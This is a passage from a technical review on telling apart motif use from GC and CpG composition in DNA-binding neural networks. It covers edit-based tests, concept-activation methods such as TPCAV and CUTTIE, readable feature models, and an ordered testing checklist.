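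Their results suggest two difficulties for DNA. First, GC content is continuous, so any division into GC-rich and GC-poor groups is somewhat arbitrary. Second, the informative examples are GC-poor sequences that the protein binds and GC-rich sequences that it doesn't, and a poorly matched dataset may contain few of either. Delzer and Bender found that having too few such examples in the validation data also makes the choice between corrected models unreliable.

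### From planted data to real genomes

Failures on planted data are probably a better guide to performance on real data than successes are. Krismer and colleagues argue that a network design that can't learn a rule from clean simulated data is unlikely to learn it from noisier or smaller experimental datasets. A design that succeeds on simulated data may still fail to learn the rule from real data, which contain cues the simulation left out. Even good performance on both kinds of data doesn't show that the planted rule operates in the cell. Similarly, an attribution method that misses a planted motif deserves little trust, but one that finds it may still mislead when GC content also predicts the label.

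The image results apply less directly to DNA models. They show that a network can rely on a diffuse signal while its maps look ordinary, but their percentages don't measure how often this happens in genomics. Images are also encoded as numbers differently from DNA, and people can't judge a sequence by eye as they can a photograph.

A simulation with both a motif and a GC difference would fill much of this gap, and *inMOTIFin* could generate the sequences. Its designers used HyenaDNA to judge how realistic simulated sequences were. Those with GC-rich backgrounds scored as the most realistic, and inserting motifs made no significant difference. A sequence can therefore score as realistic on such a test largely because of its background.

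If every base is drawn independently, GC content alone separates two classes of 500-base sequences with mean GC contents of 0.50 and 0.60 almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999, so a network would gain little accuracy by learning the motif. GC content varies more among real sequences. Adding variation within each class, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, would lower the AUC of GC content alone to 0.80. Placing the motif in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives would give the motif alone the same AUC.

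If the motif and GC content are otherwise independent, the best possible combination of the two reaches 0.90. A network that comes close to 0.90 must therefore be using both, while one at 0.80 could be using either. Researchers could train a second network on data in which the motif is equally common in both classes, so that only GC content predicts the label. If the attribution maps of both networks highlight the motif equally, the highlighting is not evidence that the first network uses the motif.

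## Tests that separate motif use from composition use

Planting a motif and a GC difference in simulated data requires training a new network. Researchers can test what an existing network relies on by editing its inputs. The most informative design compares sequences with and without the motif, at both high and ordinary GC content. Most of the studies so far covered only some of these four combinations, which is often why their results remain ambiguous.

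### Four versions of one sequence

The GC-rich sequence with the motif from the constructed model can be edited in three ways. The first edit replaces the motif with ten other bases, six of them G or C, the same number as in the motif. The second keeps the motif but lowers the GC content to 0.50. The third makes both changes. The model predicts 0.95 for the original, 0.73 without the motif, 0.27 without the GC excess and 0.05 without either. The call therefore stays positive when only the motif is removed but becomes negative when only the GC excess is removed. The motif adds 2 to the logit at either GC content, and the GC excess adds 4 with or without the motif.

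As Nagai and colleagues put it, removing a feature tests whether it is necessary, inserting it tests whether it is sufficient, and combining edits shows whether the effects simply add up. The four versions allow all three comparisons. The last one uses the interaction

$$I = (z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{GC only}}) - (z_{\text{motif only}} - z_{\text{neither}})$$

where $z$ is the logit of each version. It compares the motif's effect in GC-rich DNA with its effect in ordinary DNA, and here it is 2 − 2 = 0. Other networks would give other patterns:

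| What the network uses | Motif and high GC | High GC only | Motif only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Composition only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Both, added together | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The motif, but only in GC-rich DNA | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Either one is enough | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −6 |

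The last two rows show why testing one feature at a time can fail. If the motif works only in GC-rich DNA, removing either feature reverses the call, so two teams that each ran one test could each conclude that their feature alone explained the prediction. If either feature is enough by itself, both teams would conclude that their feature doesn't matter.

The interaction should be calculated from logits, because probabilities can show an interaction where none exists. As the insertion experiments showed, the same logit increase of 2 can raise the probability by anywhere from almost nothing to 46 percentage points, depending on the background.

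### Choosing and checking the edits

The size of the composition effect depends on how far one lowers the GC content. Lowering it to 0.55 instead of 0.50 would give a composition effect of 2, the same as the motif's. The sensible target is the average GC content of the negatives, as it is for the reference of an attribution map.

Lowering GC content also damages other binding sites. Going from 0.60 to 0.50 in a 500-base sequence means changing 50 of the 294 Gs and Cs outside the motif. If the changes fall at random, a six-base site made only of G and C, such as SP1's core, survives only about a third of the time. The apparent effect of composition could therefore come from losing a partner's motif.

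A simple control is to swap G with C at the same 50 positions. This breaks the same sites but leaves the GC content at 0.60. In the constructed model the swap has no effect, so GC content accounts for the whole change of 4. If a real network's output fell as much after the swap as after the change to A and T, the explanation could be the loss of short binding sites, but not GC content. CpGs need a separate test, because in random DNA the swap creates about as many of them as it destroys. Putting the Gs before the Cs in every unbroken run of Gs and Cs removes all CpGs without changing the count of any base. This would quickly test whether the SP1 and TBP networks respond to CpG density.

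The same four versions can show how much of a network's accuracy depends on each feature. Suppose every positive has the motif, no negative does, and GC content varies within each class with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The constructed model then has an AUC of 0.90. Replacing the motif in all the positives lowers the AUC to 0.80, while reducing their GC content by 10 percentage points lowers the AUC to 0.66.

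These tests take little computing. With ten random versions of each edit, the design requires 31 runs of the network per sequence, compared with 1,500 for a mutagenesis map of 500 bases.

### Which combinations the studies tested

| | Motif and composition | Composition only | Motif only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT on yeast origins | Origins | Shuffled origins | Not tested | Random genomic DNA |
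| HyenaDNA on SP1, TBP and MAX | Bound windows | Shuffled windows | Not tested | GC-matched genomic DNA |
| ResidualBind on RNA | Motif and GCGCGC | GCGCGC | Motif | Background RNA |

Of the three experiments, only the RNA one covered all four combinations, though it changed the composition of just six bases at one end. The other two did not put the motif into ordinary surroundings. For yeast, Piroozeh and colleagues already had suitable sequences, because their second set of negatives contained ACS matches as strong as those in real origins. If they had run these sequences through the network trained on random negatives, they would have seen whether an ACS alone is enough to make it predict an origin.

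The missing combination matters most for MAX, where Han and Kim's evidence seemed contradictory because the maps located the motif far above chance, yet shuffled positives still scored highly. Both results would make sense if either feature alone were enough, or if their effects added up. Inserting MAX's core site, CACGTG, into the GC-matched negatives could distinguish these explanations. If either feature is enough, the outputs should rise to about the level of real positives.

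For SP1 and TBP, the tests support only the conclusion that some property preserved by shuffling is enough for a high score. The motif may still raise the score when the surrounding sequence is different.

### What each test rules out and how it misleads

| Test | What it can rule out | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on composition | That this measure of composition explains the accuracy, if the classifier does poorly | Minutes, and no network | GC content misses CpGs, while counts of six-base words already include short motifs |
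| Shuffled positives | That composition is enough for a positive call, if the shuffles score low | One extra run per sequence | The shuffle keeps other confounders, and its sequences are unnatural |
| Composition-matched motif ablation | That the prediction needs this site, if the output stays the same | About ten runs per sequence, plus the site's position | A spare copy takes over, or the new bases form another motif |
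| Motif insertion | That the network ignores the motif, if the output rises | About a thousand backgrounds | The output may have levelled off, or the combination may be unlike any training sequence |
| Matched negatives | That the matched feature explains the accuracy on the new test | A new search of the genome, and sometimes retraining | The network may use a related feature that nobody matched |
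| Laboratory mutation | That the cell ignores the feature, if activity changes | Weeks of work and a laboratory | It shows what the cell responds to, whatever the network uses |

The first two tests are easy to confuse. The classifier tests the data, while the shuffled positives test one trained network. Han and Kim conclude that if shuffles score as high as the originals, the task doesn't require the order of the bases. This conclusion goes slightly too far, because another network trained on the same data might have learned to use the order.

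Shuffled sequences can also score highly for reasons other than composition. A shuffled copy has the same length as the original, so if the positives and negatives differ in length, as in the human origin data, a network that relies on length would score the original and the shuffled copy equally. Shuffling single bases also changes the number of CpGs. In average genomic DNA with 58% GC, it would raise the number in a 512-base window from about 9 to about 43. If CpGs increase the network's binding score, that rise could hide the effect of losing the motif.

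Extra copies of GC-rich motifs are common. About half of all random 500-base sequences with a GC content of 0.60 contain GGGCGG on at least one strand. Ablation should therefore remove every match, including fairly weak ones, and the control should change the same number of bases elsewhere.

The replacement can also fail. The chance that ten new bases create any one six-base word is under 1%, but if a network has learned a hundred such words, about half of the replacements would create a new one, so it is better to average over several. Matching the composition of GGGCGG exactly allows very few changes, because five Gs and one C have only six possible orders, including the original. Allowing G and C to replace each other gives 64 words with the same GC content, most of which look much less like the motif.

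Unnatural inputs affect nearly all of these tests. Nagai and colleagues warn that the results depend on how reliably the network behaves on sequences unlike its training data, so a misleading result may come from the network rather than the method. One safeguard is to create the ordinary-GC versions in two ways, by editing the positives and by inserting the motif into real negatives. If the two versions give different results, neither result is trustworthy on its own.

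Matched negatives avoid this problem because they are real DNA, but they change the prediction task. Tourne and colleagues point out that a model trained with accessibility data predicts where a factor binds in a given chromatin context, rather than where it binds at all. Anyone studying an existing network should first test it on the matched set without retraining.

### Why agreement, repetition and accuracy do not settle it

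Agreement between attribution methods partly reflects how the methods work. In the audit of five human factors, *in silico* mutagenesis and LIME, which both alter the input, had the highest rank correlation, 0.373. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which both compare the input with a reference, shared the most top positions. *Position* recommends using methods from different categories, which helps. But if two methods use shuffled references, both will cancel the contribution of composition and show none.

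Repeated training shows how much results vary because of randomness in training, but it can't correct for something every run shares. Han and Kim trained HyenaDNA on SP1 three times, with AUCs of 0.906, 0.918 and 0.909. In all three runs, the attribution maps highlighted the annotated site no more often than chance. The data contained the same shortcut each time, so the consistent results are unsurprising.

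Those AUCs also show that a model can be highly accurate even when its attribution maps miss the site. Nagai and colleagues note that sequences with similar composition can lie on different chromosomes, so testing on held-out chromosomes doesn't help.

### Testing composition as a concept inside the network

The tests above all change the input or the data. Another approach is to look for composition in the network's internal activity. TCAV, which helped people reject image models with planted confounders, trains a linear classifier on the activity of one layer to separate examples of a concept from examples without it. The classifier's weights define a direction, and TCAV then checks whether moving the layer's activity in that direction would raise or lower the network's output.

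*TPCAV* (Yang and Mahony, 2026) adapts this method to genomics. It defines a motif concept by inserting many copies of the motif into random genomic sequences. Plain TCAV gave the wrong sign in some obvious cases, such as a negative influence of the CTCF motif on predicted CTCF binding. These errors arise because several units carry redundant information. Suppose five units all respond to a motif and affect the output with weights of +10, +8, +3, +1 and −5. Together they raise the output, but the classifier may rely on the fifth. TPCAV first transforms the activity so that its components are uncorrelated. With this change, every factor's own motif had a positive influence.

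That result agrees with the biology, which makes the corrected method plausible. The team could have checked the sign more directly by comparing the network's outputs with and without the motif, since they had already made sequences with it inserted.

Yang and Mahony did deal with GC content, in two ways. The first was to remove its effect from their ranking of motifs. They inserted 12, 24 or 36 copies into 1,024 bases, which can change the composition of the whole sequence. Twelve copies of a ten-base motif made only of G and C would raise the GC content from 40% to about 47%, and 36 copies would raise it to about 61%. A classifier could detect such a concept from GC content alone. They therefore calculated

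$$IC_{GC} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \, IC_i$$

for each motif of length $k$, where $r_i$ is the share of G and C at position $i$ and $IC_i$ is the position's information content. They then used a linear regression to subtract the part of each motif's score that this number predicts.

After this correction, the factor's own motif ranked among the top three in most models. In some models, GC-rich motifs still ranked above it, and Yang and Mahony suggest that these models partly rely on GC content. The correction may be too weak for motifs with variable bases. It counts a position that can be either G or C only half as much as one that is always G, although both raise GC content equally.

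The second test treated GC-richness as a concept in its own right, using a class of GC-rich, low-complexity repeats from the human genome. The classifiers detected this class more often than any other repeat type across the binding models. The networks represented GC-richness even though a third of the negatives matched the positives in GC content and another third came from DNA next to the peaks.

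Yang and Mahony suspect that the networks use GC-richness as a stand-in for accessibility. As evidence, they examined two models from maxATAC, a system that takes measured accessibility as an input along with the DNA. GC-rich concepts generally had a positive influence in the models given only DNA, but a negative one in the two maxATAC models. One would expect this if the accessibility input had made the stand-in unnecessary. But the maxATAC models also differ from the DNA-only models in design and in the factors they predict, so training one design with and without the accessibility input would be a fairer comparison.

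TPCAV thus shows that many binding models represent GC-richness internally, and whether it raises or lowers their output. It doesn't measure how much the models' accuracy depends on GC-richness. The team also developed a way to restrict an attribution map to the part that passes through chosen concepts, and used it for motifs in BPNet. Applying the same method to a GC concept could reveal a diffuse contribution that isn't visible in an ordinary map.

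In the software's comparison with TF-MoDISco, many of TF-MoDISco's top patterns had only one high-scoring base. This is a warning sign, because Yang and Mahony think such patterns may reflect local GC content.

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (October 2026) adds statistical error control. Its method, CUTTIE, groups the units of a layer into a tree of clusters. It starts with the whole layer and tests whether each cluster carries information about the target that the rest of the layer lacks. It tests smaller clusters only if the larger cluster containing them passes. In a network that predicts accessibility in 12 cell types of zebrafish embryos, CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units. The patterns these units detect resembled known motifs.

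CUTTIE did not measure GC content, and its design would hide much of any GC effect. It subtracts the signal that all the cell types share, which the paper puts at about 94% of the total. If GC-rich DNA were more accessible by the same amount in every cell type, this step would remove the effect entirely. A baseline in the appendix suggests that this may matter, because counts of short words are much more useful for predicting the shared signal than the differences between cell types. A regression on these counts correlated with accessibility at 0.44, compared with 0.62 for the network. For differences between cell types, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.55.

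The simulations in the same work give another reason not to trust a clean motif. Some of the simulated units were shortcuts, which the network used although their motifs had no effect on the target. When the researchers picked the units with the highest relevance, five of the eight in one example were shortcuts, and their motifs looked as clean as the real ones. CUTTIE mostly avoided shortcuts, but it selected some whose motifs tended to occur with a real motif that the network didn't use. GC content could pass the test in the same way, by standing in for a real feature that the network doesn't use.

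The method's test already adjusts for the activity of the other units, and researchers could extend it to adjust for GC content and CpG density as well. If a unit with a GC-rich pattern passed the original test but failed the extended one, it would carry no detectable information beyond composition.

### Models built from named features

Explaining a network is unnecessary if a readable model performs nearly as well. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) builds such models from features like the GC fraction, CpG density and motif counts. It fits linear models, decision trees and other readable types, and reduces each to ten features. A language model proposes some of the features. The software then checks whether each feature is selected consistently in random subsamples, whether it predicts the target on its own, and how much accuracy the model loses without it.

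One test concerned Polycomb proteins, which silence genes and leave a chemical mark on histones. Researchers blocked the enzyme that adds the mark, then lifted the block. The mark returned quickly to some sites and spread to others later. Models classified 1,860 fast segments and 3,929 slow ones using 200 bases of each. The best model reached an AUC of 0.87. CpG density alone reached 0.84, which is more than 90% of the best model's improvement over random guessing. Models limited to bases at fixed positions reached only 0.64.

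A language model trained on the literature might have suggested the expected answer, so Saveliev and colleagues repeated the analysis without telling it that the task involved Polycomb. CpG density ranked first again, as it did in a linear model whose features didn't come from a language model. The method can also find features other than composition. For sites where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA pauses, particular bases at fixed positions were highly informative, and the models reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96.

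In the Polycomb example, a black-box network with an AUC of 0.87 might have produced attribution maps with several convincing motifs. The readable model clearly shows that those motifs have little left to explain. When a network does much better than the readable models, the part worth explaining is the difference in performance.

The roles of named features can still be ambiguous when the features are correlated. If a model contains both CpG density and the GC fraction, dropping one may barely reduce its accuracy because the other compensates, much as a spare copy of a motif does. The model can also detect only the features it is given. Saveliev and colleagues have applied the software to the predictions of AlphaGenome, a network that predicts hundreds of kinds of genomic data. The results show that named features can reproduce some of the network's output, but the network may compute that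 output differently.

### An order for the tests

*Position* orders its checks by effort, starting with at least three attribution methods. To tell motif use from composition use, it makes more sense to start by checking the data, which takes less work and doesn't depend on any attribution map.

1. **Compare the classes without the network.** Train simple classifiers on length, GC content, CpG density and counts of short words, one at a time. If one of them comes close to the network's AUC, that feature is the main suspect.
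2. **Run the network on dinucleotide-shuffled positives.** If their scores fall to the level of the negatives, composition is not enough for a positive call. If they stay high, check that length or another property that survives shuffling isn't responsible.
3. **Test all four combinations on a few hundred positives.** Include the G–C swap and an unrelated replacement as controls, and report the average logits along with the share of calls that change.
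4. **Insert the motif into real negatives at several GC levels.** This checks the third step on natural backgrounds.
5. **Test the same network on negatives matched for the suspect feature.** Retrain only if the accuracy collapses, then repeat the second and third steps on the new network.
6. **Go to the laboratory for claims about the cell.**

The motif for the third step should come from independent binding data where possible. If it comes from the network's own maps, it should be named carefully. *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes* (2026) lists zinc-finger proteins that are easy to match by accident because their motifs look like ordinary GC-rich DNA, and labels matches to them separately from matches to the intended factor. A pattern that matches only proteins on such a list should be tested as a possible composition signal.

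Researchers could use the same design in the laboratory. Reporter assays can measure the activity of thousands of synthetic sequences at once, so researchers could test the four versions of each sequence and compare the results with the network's predictions. If the measured activity depended only on the motif but the predictions also depended on GC content, the network would probably have learned a difference specific to its training data. However, the assay would test the sequences outside their normal place in the genome, so it could miss effects that depend on the surrounding chromatin.

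Experiments in living cells can also control for composition. Saveliev and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting 377 bases with no Gs just after the start of a human gene abolished the pausing there. Reversing the insert put Gs in the RNA, and the pausing returned. The insert's GC content was the same in both directions, so GC content could not have caused the difference.
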